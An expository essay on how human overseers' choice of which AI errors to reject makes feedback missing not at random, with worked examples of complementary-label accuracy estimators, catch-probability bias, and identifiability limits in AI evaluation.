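# When human overseers choose which errors to reveal: feedback missing not at random in AI evaluation and training

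## Rejections as feedback, and why it matters who picks them

Human feedback on an AI system is what people report about its output: that an answer is right, that one answer is better than another, or that something in it is wrong. Developers use these reports to measure how well a system performs and to improve it through training. Much of this feedback says only that an answer or option is wrong, without supplying the right one, and the person giving it usually chooses which error to mention. People therefore report errors that are easy to see more often than errors that are hard to see, and a developer who treats the reported errors as a fair sample of all errors can badly misjudge the system. Statisticians have studied the general problem since the 1970s as one of missing data. In its most difficult form, which they call *missing not at random*, a value is absent for reasons connected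 with the value itself.

A medical multiple-choice question shows how the problem arises. A patient has a rash, aching joints and fatigue, and the question offers four diagnoses: heart failure, lupus, Lyme disease and parvovirus infection. Suppose the right answer is Lyme disease and an AI system chose lupus. A cardiologist who reads the question can't name the disease, because telling the other three apart is work for other specialists, but she is sure it isn't heart failure and says so. Her statement is true, but it doesn't show whether the system is right, because lupus is still one of the three remaining candidates.

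An *ordinary label* gives the correct option for an item ("Lyme disease"). A *complementary label* rules out one option without identifying the correct one ("not heart failure"). *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to study learning from such labels. Rejecting one of K options leaves K − 1 candidates, so a single rejection identifies the correct answer only when K = 2. If the four diagnoses start out equally likely, an ordinary label supplies log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, while a complementary label supplies only log₂ (4/3), about 0.42 bits, provided that the choice of which option to reject gives no further hint.

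Such labels were first attractive because picking an incorrect class from a long list takes less work than picking the correct one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give a newer reason in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*: as AI systems take on problems that span several specialisms, no single expert can check a whole answer, but each can still rule out what belongs to their own field. People outside the field are a poor substitute. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) notes that they cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate.

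Developers can use complementary labels for evaluation and training. In evaluation, they estimate the system's accuracy, the share of questions on which it chooses the right option. A system can avoid the rejected option and still be wrong (one that avoids heart failure could still choose either of two other wrong options), so the evaluator has to convert the rate at which it avoids rejected options into an estimate of accuracy. That conversion depends on an assumption about how people choose what they reject. In training, developers adjust the system to give less probability to rejected options, hoping that over many questions the right ones will end up with the highest probability.

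### The same rejection under different rules

Ishida and colleagues assumed that each wrong option is equally likely to be the one revealed, with probability 1/(K − 1), or one in three in the medical example. This is the *uniform assumption*. They also described a way of collecting labels that makes this assumption plausible, in which the collector picks one class at random and asks the annotator whether the item belongs to it. A "yes" produces an ordinary label and a "no" a complementary one. Yin and colleagues build their protocol on the same idea, sending each question to a randomly chosen specialist. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) extends it to a random set of options, where "no" rejects every option in the set and "yes" keeps them all as candidates. In each of these designs, the options are picked at random before anyone judges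 them.

People choose differently when left to themselves. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave two reasons in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*. The first is that the choice depends on the item. An annotator looking at a handwritten 3 is more likely to say "not 1" than "not 8", since an 8 looks much more like a 3. The second is that annotators tend to name what they know. Someone familiar with monkeys but not with prairie dogs will probably say that a meerkat is not a monkey. Either reason could explain the cardiologist's "not heart failure".

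Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* introduces the general problem with the Monty Hall puzzle, which shows why this matters even when every rejection is true. A car stands behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Because he always opens one of the other doors and never the one with the car, door 1 keeps its one-in-three chance and door 2 now has a two-in-three chance. If he had instead tossed a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3 and happened to reveal a goat, the two closed doors would be equally likely to hide the car. The contestant sees the same goat in both cases, but the odds differ because the host follows a different rule. The contestant's door corresponds to the system's answer in the medical example. If an overseer, like the host, always rejected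 some other option, the rejections would give no information about whether the system's answer is right.

### Missing completely at random, at random and not at random

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that makes data missing. In our case, each of the four diagnoses is right or wrong, and the doctor's verdict reveals which for one diagnosis and leaves the others hidden. The *propensity* is the probability that a given item or option receives feedback, and the conditions differ in what they allow it to depend on.

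In *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2023) write u for the complete data on a question, u_obs for the part the analyst can see, and s for the pattern of what is visible and hidden.

- Feedback is *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if P(s | u) = P(s): whether someone gives it has nothing to do with the data, seen or unseen.
- It is *missing at random* (MAR) if P(s | u) = P(s | u_obs): whether someone gives it depends only on what is on record.
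- It is *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the second equation fails, so that feedback still depends on the unseen value after the analyst has taken everything recorded into account.

Suppose the doctor can judge any single diagnosis she is shown. If a computer picks one of the four diagnoses at random and she reports her verdict whether she accepts or rejects it, the feedback is missing completely at random (MCAR).

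Now suppose she chooses the option herself, based on its wording. She is three times as likely to pick an option that mentions the heart as any other, and she reports her verdict whether the option is right or wrong. Heart failure then has a propensity of one half and each of the other diagnoses one sixth, so verdicts on heart disease will be overrepresented. The feedback is selected but still MAR, because among options with similar wording, those she examined are wrong exactly as often as those she passed over. An analyst can correct the imbalance by giving each verdict on a non-cardiac option three times the weight.

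In a third version, she considers all four options but names only the one that seems most plainly wrong to her. Her judgment depends partly on a photograph of the rash that isn't in the record. She names heart failure for this patient, but would have named lupus for another patient with the same written description and a different photograph. The feedback is MNAR because her choice depends on how wrong each option seems to her, which the record doesn't capture, so weighting by recorded features can't correct for it.

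The MAR case requires the doctor to report the verdict whether the option is right or wrong. If she must always name a *wrong* option, a preference based on wording no longer satisfies MAR. She may prefer to reject heart failure, but when heart failure is the right answer she has to reject something else, so her choice depends on the hidden answer. Grünwald and Halpern analyze such cases using *coarsening at random*, which extends MAR to partial information. It requires a given rejection to be equally likely whichever of the remaining options is right. Under this condition, let g₁ to g₄ be the probabilities that she rejects each option when it is wrong. If option 1 is right, then g₂ + g₃ + g₄ = 1. If option 2 is right, then g₁ + g₃ + g₄ = 1. Subtracting gives g₁ = g₂, and repeating the step for the other pairs makes all four equal to one third. Coarsening at random is therefore equivalent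 to the uniform assumption for an overseer who always names exactly one wrong option, on questions where any option might be right. Grünwald and Halpern work through the case of three overlapping observations, where the corresponding probability is one half. They also show that coarsening at random holds for any preference among questions if the question is chosen first and independently of the truth.

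Labels can fail the condition in other ways. *Arbor* (2026), a paper on sorting images into a tree of categories, considers labels that sometimes name a broad category instead of a precise one. A class that is new to the system always gets a broad label, while its neighbours in the tree sometimes get precise ones, so how broad a label is gives information about what the image shows.

Whether feedback is MAR or MNAR also depends on which variables the analyst considers. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define both conditions relative to a chosen set of variables, and observe that applied researchers often reason about causes instead, such as why a clinician would order a particular test. Here, the analyst would ask why the doctor spoke about this option. If a photograph guided her choice of what to examine, filing the photograph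 may make the feedback MAR instead of MNAR.

But recording and using more variables is not always safer. For example, doctors might comment only when the clinic is quiet, which is unrelated to the disease, and a case might get a "second opinion" flag if the disease is rare or the clinic is busy. Among flagged cases, those from quiet days are mostly rare diseases, and only those cases get comments. Adjusting for the flag therefore creates a dependence between commenting and the rarity of the disease that was absent before. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues reject the common advice to include every available variable.

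Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) recount in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin wrote in 1976 of observed data being "observed at random" and did not define MCAR. His MAR condition concerned only the pattern of missing values that had actually occurred. If the doctor ruled on every option in one batch of questions, nothing would be missing and the condition would hold automatically, even if her habits would have hidden some options in the next batch. Seaman and colleagues use *everywhere MAR* for the stricter condition, which covers every pattern that might have occurred. The usual guarantees about how estimates behave over repeated samples require everywhere MAR.

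Under MAR, an analyst can recover features of the complete data from the visible part. Under MNAR, this requires further assumptions, as Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues explain in *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022). The recorded feedback alone cannot show which condition holds. MNAR affects some quantities more than others, though. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal cite the case–control study, in which researchers sample sick and healthy people at different rates. A standard logistic regression on such a sample gets the intercept wrong, and therefore the overall frequency of the disease, but it correctly estimates the odds ratios that link the disease to its possible causes. An accuracy estimate resembles the overall frequency, whereas a trained classifier may be more like the odds ratios, because it only has to rank the right option above the others.

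### Selection, noise and silence

All the rejections so far have been true, and the trouble came from *selection*, the uneven choice of which errors to mention. *Noise* is a different fault, in which the rejection is false, as when the cardiologist rejects Lyme disease, the right answer. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026) make this distinction in *CAVA*, a method for finding faulty complementary labels. They call a rejection valid if it names any wrong class, and "diagonal noise" if it names the true class. Diagonal noise is particularly harmful in training because it teaches the system to suppress the correct answer.

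A set of labels can be free of noise and still heavily selected. The usual check on label quality is to have a second expert review the labels. That expert will catch a mistaken "not Lyme disease" and confirm a correct "not heart failure" every time, but the review will not reveal that nobody has ruled on lupus.

*Silence*, the absence of any feedback on an item, is harder to interpret than either. The doctor may have found nothing to object to, been unable to tell, or never opened the question. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) allows for silence by letting an item carry from zero to K − 1 complementary labels, so the same scheme covers an unlabelled question and one on which several specialists have each rejected an option. Rubin's conditions apply to silence too, and *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning* (2019) states them for data in which some items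 have no label. If the doctor skips every tenth question, her silence is MCAR. If she skips questions based only on their length, it is MAR. If she skips questions where the patient's condition baffles her for reasons missing from the written description, it is MNAR, and the system is likely to do badly on those questions too.

### Overseers who do not see the answer, and users who do

The cardiologist judged the options without knowing which one the system had chosen, and Yin and colleagues likewise have their specialists rule on an option without reference to the system's answer. For an overseer in this position, selection mainly concerns which option she rejects, and an evaluation depends on how often that option is the system's choice.

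A user in conversation with the system, by contrast, asks about the patient, receives the answer "lupus", and objects to it. The rejected option is now always the system's own, so the objection certainly applies to what the system said. Selection now depends on *which answers* users object to at all, and the propensity that matters belongs to the item rather than the option.

Some of these objections are more informative than others. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) distinguish between users only saying that the answer is wrong, pointing out the problem, and explaining how to fix it. "That's wrong" amounts to a complementary label. "It can't be lupus, the blood test was negative" is a complementary label with a reason, and "it's Lyme disease" is an ordinary label. Some reactions don't report an error. For example, a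 user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan has added a requirement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filter out such cases because they reflect one person's wishes.

Both kinds of overseer can fail to reject the wrong answer "lupus". The cardiologist passes over it because heart failure is easier to reject. The user lets it stand because it sounds reasonable and he doesn't know the right answer, which is why he asked.

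## How chosen rejections distort an accuracy estimate

The simplest use of complementary labels is to estimate a system's accuracy when nobody can supply the right answers. Yin and colleagues designed a procedure for this, which they call partitioned human supervision. Each of the K options on a question has its own specialist. For every question, a computer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is that specialist's option. A "no" produces a complementary label, as in the scheme of Ishida and colleagues. The cardiologist in the medical example would see about a quarter of the questions and say only whether the correct answer to each is heart failure.

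Whichever option is right, the draw picks that option's specialist with probability 1/K, so the questions that receive complementary labels are a random sample of all the questions. The evaluator runs the system on them and records q, the share on which its answer differs from the rejected option.

### From avoided rejections to accuracy

Let A be the system's true accuracy. When the system is right it always avoids the rejected option, because a true rejection never names the right answer. When it is wrong it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and under the uniform assumption the rejection falls on that same option with probability 1/(K − 1). So

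q = A + (1 − A)(1 − 1/(K − 1)) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives the estimator

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, this is 3q − 2. A system that avoids the rejected option on 90% of questions has an estimated accuracy of 70%. One that guesses at random avoids it 75% of the time, so its estimated accuracy is 25%, which is correct. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) gives an identity that includes this formula as a special case, and recommends using it to choose a model's settings when developers have no ordinary labels to check against.

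Multiplying q by K − 1 also multiplies its sampling error. With n complementary labels, the estimate has variance (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n ordinary labels, so it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. For a system with 60% accuracy on four-option questions, that is about 4.3. The number falls towards K − 1 as accuracy approaches 100%, and rises steeply when accuracy is low and there are many options, reaching 71 at 20% accuracy with 16 options.

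Yin and colleagues checked the estimator on four benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedQA (US medical licensing questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and a multiple-choice version of the MATH competition problems. They used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano for MATH and GPT-5-nano for the rest. The table gives their estimates in percent, averaged over three runs, with the typical standard deviation within a run in brackets. Each estimate used 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA.

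| Benchmark | Options | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Accuracy on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 92.7 |
| GPQA | 4 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 59.5 |
| MATH | 5 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.2 |

The complementary estimates are close to the right values but much less precise. On MMLU-Pro their variance is about eleven times that of the ordinary estimates, as the formula predicts. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend combining both kinds of label and weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. With nine complementary labels for every ordinary one, the combined estimate for MMLU-Pro was 77.97%, equal to the full-benchmark figure to two decimal places.

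Two other datasets in the study look more like divided expertise. In one, the task is to identify a Japanese company's industry, out of 16, from its financial report. With 496 reports, the complementary labels alone gave an accuracy of 10.8% with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. With 3,269 reports, the standard deviation fell to 5.9 points. The other dataset contains medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, where complementary labels gave 68.8% and ordinary labels 70.4%.

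No specialist took part in these experiments. For the benchmarks, a program with access to the right answer drew one of the wrong options at random. For the financial reports and medical abstracts, the researchers turned each known answer into one "yes" and K − 1 "no"s. Yin and colleagues explain that collecting real judgments on tasks beyond any single expert would have cost too much. The experiments confirm the algebra and show how large the sampling error is, but the uniform assumption held because it was built into the code.

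### When the overseer picks the rejection

Yin and colleagues warn that the estimator becomes biased if raters choose which wrong option to reject, for instance by naming the most plausible one. They don't work out by how much. The calculation needs only one change to the derivation above: in place of 1/(K − 1), put the *catch probability* π, the chance that the rejected option is the one the system chose, given that the system was wrong. All rejections are still true. The system then avoids the rejected option with certainty when it is right and with probability 1 − π when it is wrong, so q = 1 − π(1 − A). Putting this into the estimator gives

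expected estimate = (K − 1)[1 − π(1 − A)] − (K − 2) = 1 − (K − 1)π(1 − A).

The estimator multiplies the true error rate, 1 − A, by (K − 1)π, which equals 1 under the uniform assumption. The results below are for a system that is right 60% of the time on four-option questions.

| Catch probability π | Share avoiding the rejected option, q | Expected estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
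| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

The catch probability is zero for an overseer who, like the Monty Hall host, always rejects something other than the system's answer, and one for an overseer who sees the answer and rejects it whenever it is wrong. In the second case, q is already the accuracy, so converting it gives an impossible figure.

Overestimates of accuracy are harder to notice than underestimates. If an estimate falls below zero, the evaluator can tell at once that an assumption has failed. But when π is too low, the expected estimate always lies between the true accuracy and 1, so it looks like an ordinary good result.

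More labels reduce only the random part of the error. For the 60% system with π = 0.1, the usual 95% interval is roughly 0.81 to 0.95 after 300 labels and 0.873 to 0.887 after 30,000, so the extra labels only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong value. The standard error is also smaller than it would be with honest random rejections (0.034 against 0.059 at 300 labels), so the biased estimate looks more precise. Yin and colleagues prove that their estimate is unlikely to be far from the true accuracy in large samples, but the proof relies on the uniform assumption. An evaluator who doesn't know π can at best give a range for the accuracy.

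### Why the system's mistakes matter as much as the overseer's habits

The catch probability does not belong to the overseer alone. On a given question, let p_k be the probability that the system, if wrong, picks wrong option k, and let r_k be the probability that the overseer rejects that option. If the overseer hasn't seen the system's answer, the two choices are independent once the question is fixed, and the catch probability on that question is the sum of p_k r_k over the wrong options. Since the p_k add up to one and so do the r_k,

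π − 1/(K − 1) = Σ (p_k − 1/(K − 1))(r_k − 1/(K − 1)).

The right-hand side is zero if the probabilities in either set are all equal. For example, an overseer who always rejects heart failure when it is wrong does not bias the estimate for a system whose errors fall equally on all the wrong diagnoses. The estimate can be biased when the probabilities vary in both sets. If the overseer rejects the options the system tends to choose, the sum is positive and the estimate is too low. If the overseer rejects options the system would never choose, the sum is negative and the estimate is too high. The overall π is the average over all the questions the system gets wrong.

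This also exposes a gap in the usual statement of the uniform assumption, which requires each wrong option to be equally likely to be rejected, given the right answer. Yin and colleagues treat an option as a position on the page, A to D, and shuffle the positions for every question. If an overseer always rejects the silliest option, the shuffle spreads the rejections evenly over the four letters. The stated condition then holds, and a check of letter frequencies would find nothing wrong, but π could be close to zero. The derivation requires the rejection to be unrelated to the system's choice among the wrong options.

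Language models' errors tend to cluster on particular wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed the same question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared ten models with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When the models chose among lettered options and answered incorrectly, they picked the students' most popular wrong option 49% to 59% of the time and the least popular one 12% to 19% of the time.

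Easy rejections are also common. An option that almost nobody picks is safe to rule out, and *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* found that 68% of 2,948 wrong options each attracted fewer than 5% of candidates. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) counted a wrong option as working if at least 5% of students chose it and it did not attract stronger students more than weaker ones. At a nursing school in Hong Kong, they found that 47% of four-option questions had at most one such option.

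From the figures in Liu and colleagues, we can calculate what would happen if an overseer always rejected the option that students found least tempting, or always the most tempting one. Students' choices are only a proxy for what an expert would find obvious, and real overseers would be less consistent. The formula gives these values for the smallest and largest Qwen models in the study.

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate if the overseer rejects the least tempting option | Estimate if the overseer rejects the most tempting option |
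|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 44% | 74% | 14% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 86% | 94% | 76% |

π can differ even for the same overseer and the same model. When Liu and colleagues scored the full text of each option instead of its letter, the share of the larger model's errors that fell on the least popular option rose from 16% to 27%, not far from the one third that the estimator assumes.

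### Comparing systems

The estimator still ranks two systems correctly in expectation if both have the same nonzero catch probability π, because the expected estimate then rises with true accuracy. If their catch probabilities differ, it ranks them by π(1 − A), the rate at which rejections match a system's answers, and this can reverse the order. Suppose an overseer prefers to reject obviously wrong options. One system is right 60% of the time and makes obvious errors, so π = 0.5. Another is right 50% of the time but makes subtle errors, so π = 0.1. On four-option questions, the expected estimate is 1 − 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40 for the better system and 1 − 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for the worse one.

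Differences that large may be unusual among similar models. If we apply the formula to all ten models in Liu and colleagues' study, an overseer who always rejected the most tempting option would rank them correctly, although every estimate would be too low. One who always rejected the least tempting option would swap a single pair: Llama 8B, with a true accuracy of 61%, would score 78%, and Qwen 1.5B, with 59%, would score 82%. The gap between the two best models would also shrink from four points to about a tenth of a point. The rankings are more accurate than the estimates themselves because these models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap most among accurate models and among those from the same developer, and suggests that some wrong answers may be "closer" to correct, which would lead better models to choose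 them. Comparing a strong model with a weak one, or models from different developers, is therefore riskier.

Rankings also matter when developers use the estimate to improve a system. Yin and colleagues used the estimate to guide ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for ways to organize calls to a language model by proposing designs, testing them and keeping the best. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones on GPQA, MATH and the medical abstracts. Yin and colleagues tried both the raw share q and the converted estimate as the score, and reported whichever did better. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the conversion. On the medical abstracts, it reached 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the conversion.

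They attribute the differences to the conversion, which multiplies the variance by (K − 1)², but chance in separate searches seems a likelier explanation. The conversion enlarges real differences between designs by the same proportion as the noise, and a higher q always gives a higher converted estimate, so both scores would pick the same design on the same labels. The GPQA search had only 88 validation questions with one complementary label each, so the standard error of an estimate near 47% is about 12 points.

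Those labels were again synthetic. *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested model selection with labels that people had chosen. Crowd workers saw an image and four randomly drawn class names, and picked one that did not apply, known as a complementary label. Choosing a learning rate with only these labels produced classifiers up to about five percentage points less accurate on test images than choosing it with the same number of ordinary labels. The workers' choice of which class to reject is only one possible cause, since some of the rejections were false and complementary labels give imprecise estimates even when they are correct and randomly chosen.

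### Is the protocol uniform by construction?

Yin and colleagues state that their protocol makes the uniform assumption hold "by construction". The computer, not the specialist, decides which option to ask about, so a specialist's preference for obvious rejections can't directly influence that choice. The guarantee still requires every specialist to answer, to answer correctly, and to be responsible for exactly one option. Yin and colleagues say a more robust version should handle biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields, and suggest treating uncertainty as a type of noise.

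That suggestion works if specialists guess, but selection returns if they abstain. Suppose each question has one tempting wrong option and two plainly wrong ones, and the system always picks the tempting one when it errs. Specialists reject a plainly wrong option 90% of the time but the tempting one only 40% of the time, and otherwise decline to answer. Although the computer drew all the options equally often, the tempting option makes up 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.18 of the recorded rejections instead of one third, and the expected accuracy estimate for a 60% accurate system is 0.78.

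Experts are likely to abstain even on claims from their own field. *SFBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific claims, found that the experts it recruited in four areas of materials science tended to write claims too narrow for a colleague in the same area to assess with confidence.

Forcing specialists to answer replaces abstentions with errors, and the effect of those errors depends on their direction. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine worked through four cases each, and tended to "pull" cases from outside their specialty into it. In the protocol, this would produce a false "yes". Suppose that, on the same questions, specialists wrongly claim the tempting option three times in ten and otherwise answer correctly. The tempting option is then missing from some of the rejections, and the complementary labels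 give an expected estimate of 0.69 for the 60% system. The ordinary labels give 0.55, because false labels mark many of the system's right answers as wrong. The evaluator could at least take a gap like this between the two estimates as a warning.

A false "no" lowers the complementary estimate. If specialists fail to recognize the right answer as theirs one time in ten and make no other mistakes, the expected estimate for the 60% system is about 0.55. The real miss rate could be higher. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, general practitioners and psychiatrists who watched video cases under-diagnosed 71% of the patients with more than one illness, and did worse when a case lay partly outside their field. However, they had to think of the diagnoses themselves, and a direct question about one disease may be easier. Patients with more than one illness also break the assumption that each question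 has a single right answer.

Fields of expertise rarely divide as neatly as answer options. *Education Research*, a study of requests for advice between hospital departments, proposes that doctors mistake their own expertise for common knowledge and dismiss unfamiliar cases as beyond their scope, which leaves some conditions claimed by two specialties and others by none. In the medical example, Lyme disease and parvovirus are both infections, so one infectious-disease specialist might be responsible for both. If each specialist reports only whether the answer lies in their field, and the answer is Lyme disease, the cardiologist and the rheumatologist say "no" and the infectious-disease specialist says "yes". Nobody rejects parvovirus, so the catch probability on these questions is zero for a system that mistakes Lyme disease for parvovirus.

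## Why the feedback on record cannot correct itself

An evaluator who doesn't know the catch probability π cannot work it out from the rejections alone. The rejections provide only one number, the share of questions on which the system avoids the rejected option, and that share depends on both π and the system's accuracy.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and users rate 200 of them, 120 as good and 80 as bad, and every rating is correct. The table shows three possibilities for all 1,000 answers.

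| Good answers in total | Share of good answers that users rate | Share of bad answers that users rate | Good answers among the 800 unrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20% | 20% | 480 (60%) |
| 840 | 14.3% | 50% | 720 (90%) |
| 360 | 33.3% | 12.5% | 240 (30%) |

All three rows produce 120 good ratings, 80 bad ratings and 800 silences. In the first row, whether users give feedback doesn't depend on quality, so the feedback is MCAR. In the second, users speak up mainly to complain, and in the third, mainly to praise, perhaps because they don't notice the errors. The feedback in both of these rows is MNAR. With suitable rating rates, any total of good outputs from 120 to 920 would fit the same counts equally well.

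A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it uniquely. The share of good answers isn't identified here. The record gives two independent facts, that users rate 20% of answers and that 60% of the rated answers are good. But there are three unknowns: the share of good answers, the rate at which users rate good answers, and the rate at which they rate bad ones. Collecting 100,000 answers would make the two facts more precise without adding a third. Recording each answer's topic or length doesn't help either, because there are still two facts and three unknowns within every topic and at every length.

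### Every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) showed in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that this problem is general. For any MNAR model an analyst fits, there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. Their construction has four steps, shown here for the second row of the table.

1. Fit the MNAR model. It puts the number of good answers at 840, with rating rates of 14.3% and 50%.
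2. Split the fitted model into a part that the record can check and a part that it can't. In symbols, the model becomes f(y_obs, r) × f(y_mis | y_obs, r), where y_obs and y_mis are the recorded and missing values and r is the pattern of what is missing. The checkable part is that 12% of answers have a good rating, 8% have a bad rating and 80% have none. The uncheckable part is that 90% of the unrated answers are good.
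3. Keep the checkable part and replace the other with what MAR implies, namely that unrated answers are like rated answers with the same recorded features. This example has no recorded features, so 60% of the 800 unrated answers, or 480, become good.
4. Put the parts back together. The new model has 600 good answers and a rating rate of 20% for good and bad alike. It is MAR, and it still predicts 120 good ratings, 80 bad ratings and 800 silences.

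The gaps have to be filled using the rated answers. The general formula in the 2008 paper instead uses the MNAR model's own estimate for the whole set, which is 84% good here, and Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, point out that the result isn't always MAR. Filling the 800 gaps at 84% would give 792 good and 208 bad answers in total, with rating rates of 15% and 38%, so feedback would still depend on quality. The paper's formula for a single value that is either recorded or missing uses the rated cases, and gives 480 good answers among the 800. The general conclusion still holds for data that can take only finitely many values. Morikawa and colleagues credit Robins and Gill with a 1997 proof that some MAR model fits any record of such data exactly.

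The theorem doesn't show that MAR is true, or even likely. The two models match on everything on record but differ on the 800 unrated answers. Statisticians sometimes test MAR against an MNAR alternative, but as Molenberghs and colleagues explain, such a test is only valid if the alternative model is correct, which we can't establish from the record.

Molenberghs and colleagues use the example of a survey from the month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. The aim was to estimate the share of people who would attend and vote yes, but many respondents answered "don't know". Nine models of these missing answers gave estimates from about 74% to 89%. Four of the nine reproduced the recorded answers exactly but still gave different estimates for the missing ones. The MAR counterparts of those four all gave 89.2%, close to the actual result of 88.5%, and Molenberghs and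 colleagues conclude that MAR is a sensible main analysis. Models that reproduce the same record exactly must share one counterpart, so the agreement among the counterparts doesn't support this conclusion. The match with the vote does, but only for this survey, and it was known only after the count.

### Models that appear to correct for selection

Analysts who suspect MNAR usually choose between two kinds of model. Let Y be an answer's quality and R indicate whether anyone rated it. A *selection model* describes the quality of all answers, then how the chance of being rated depends on quality: P(Y, R) = P(Y) P(R | Y). A *pattern-mixture model* describes the quality of rated and unrated answers separately, then weights each group by its share of all answers: P(Y, R) = P(Y | R) P(R).

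Bayes' rule converts a selection model into a pattern-mixture model and vice versa. In the second row of the table, written as a selection model, 84% of answers are good, and users rate 14.3% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Written as a pattern-mixture model, 60% of the rated answers and 90% of the unrated ones are good. The guess is obvious in the pattern-mixture model because the 90% describes answers that nobody has rated, whereas the selection model hides it in two rating rates that look like ordinary estimates.

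The textbook section *Nonignorable missing data* works through a similar conversion for blood pressure. Its example assumes that low readings are missing more often than high ones, which gives an average of 151.6 for the recorded readings and 138.6 for the missing ones. The 13-point gap comes entirely from the rates the example assumes.

Selection models can still give a definite answer, and seem to estimate the bias from the data, if the analyst assumes enough about the distribution of scores and how the chance of a rating depends on the score. Suppose users score answers from 1 to 3 and again rate 200 out of 1,000, giving 80 ones, 80 twos and 40 threes. One analyst assumes that the full set has as many ones as threes, and that the chance of a rating changes by equal steps as the score rises. Both assumptions hold only if the full set has 300 ones, 400 twos and 300 threes, with rating rates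 of 26.7%, 20% and 13.3%. This analyst would report that users are more likely to rate poor answers and that the true average is 2.0 instead of the observed 1.8.

Another analyst assumes that users are equally likely to rate any answer, and concludes that there are 400 ones, 400 twos and 200 threes. Both models fit the recorded ratings perfectly. The first analyst found a bias only by assuming that the full set of ratings is symmetric, which leaves selection as the only possible cause of the lopsided ratings on record.

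The best-known selection model, by Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, relies on the bell curve in a similar way. Its original application was to women's labour supply, where economists observe wages only for women who have jobs. The outcome is Y = xβ + ε, and it appears in the data only if zγ + u is above zero, where x and z are recorded variables and ε and u are unrecorded influences. If ε and u are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and u has variance 1, the average recorded outcome is

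E(Y | recorded) = xβ + ρσλ(zγ),

where σ is the standard deviation of ε and λ is the ratio of the normal density to the normal cumulative probability. The analyst first estimates γ from the pattern of who appears in the data, then adds λ to the regression as an extra variable to absorb the bias.

If x and z contain the same variables, however, λ is a nonlinear function of variables the regression already includes. The analyst can separate it from the linear term xβ only because the assumed normal distribution determines its shape. Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, describe it as well understood that, without an assumed error distribution, such models aren't identified unless some variable affects selection but not the outcome. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, note that even a model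 with a normally distributed outcome and logistic selection can fail to be identified. When each answer is simply good or bad, a single proportion fully describes the outcome's distribution, so its shape can't help identify the model.

### Facts that do identify the answer

Nabi and colleagues show that recovering the full data requires, above all, the probability that a case is fully observed given its true values. In the example, the number of good answers is 120 / P(rated | good), so a rating rate of 14.3% among good answers gives 840 and a rate of 33.3% gives 360. The evaluator could estimate the number directly by checking a random sample of the unrated answers. Otherwise, the evaluator needs outside knowledge of how the feedback arises.

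One possibility is an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether people give feedback but is unrelated to the quality of the answers. Suppose the website shows a prominent rating request on 500 randomly chosen answers. Users rate 140 of these, 96 as good and 44 as bad. They rate 60 of the other 500, 24 as good and 36 as bad. The totals are still 120 and 80, but the request has brought in 80 extra ratings, of which 72 are good. If the answers behind these extra ratings are typical of those that remain unrated, then 72/80 = 90% of the unrated answers are good, and the total number of good answers is 840.

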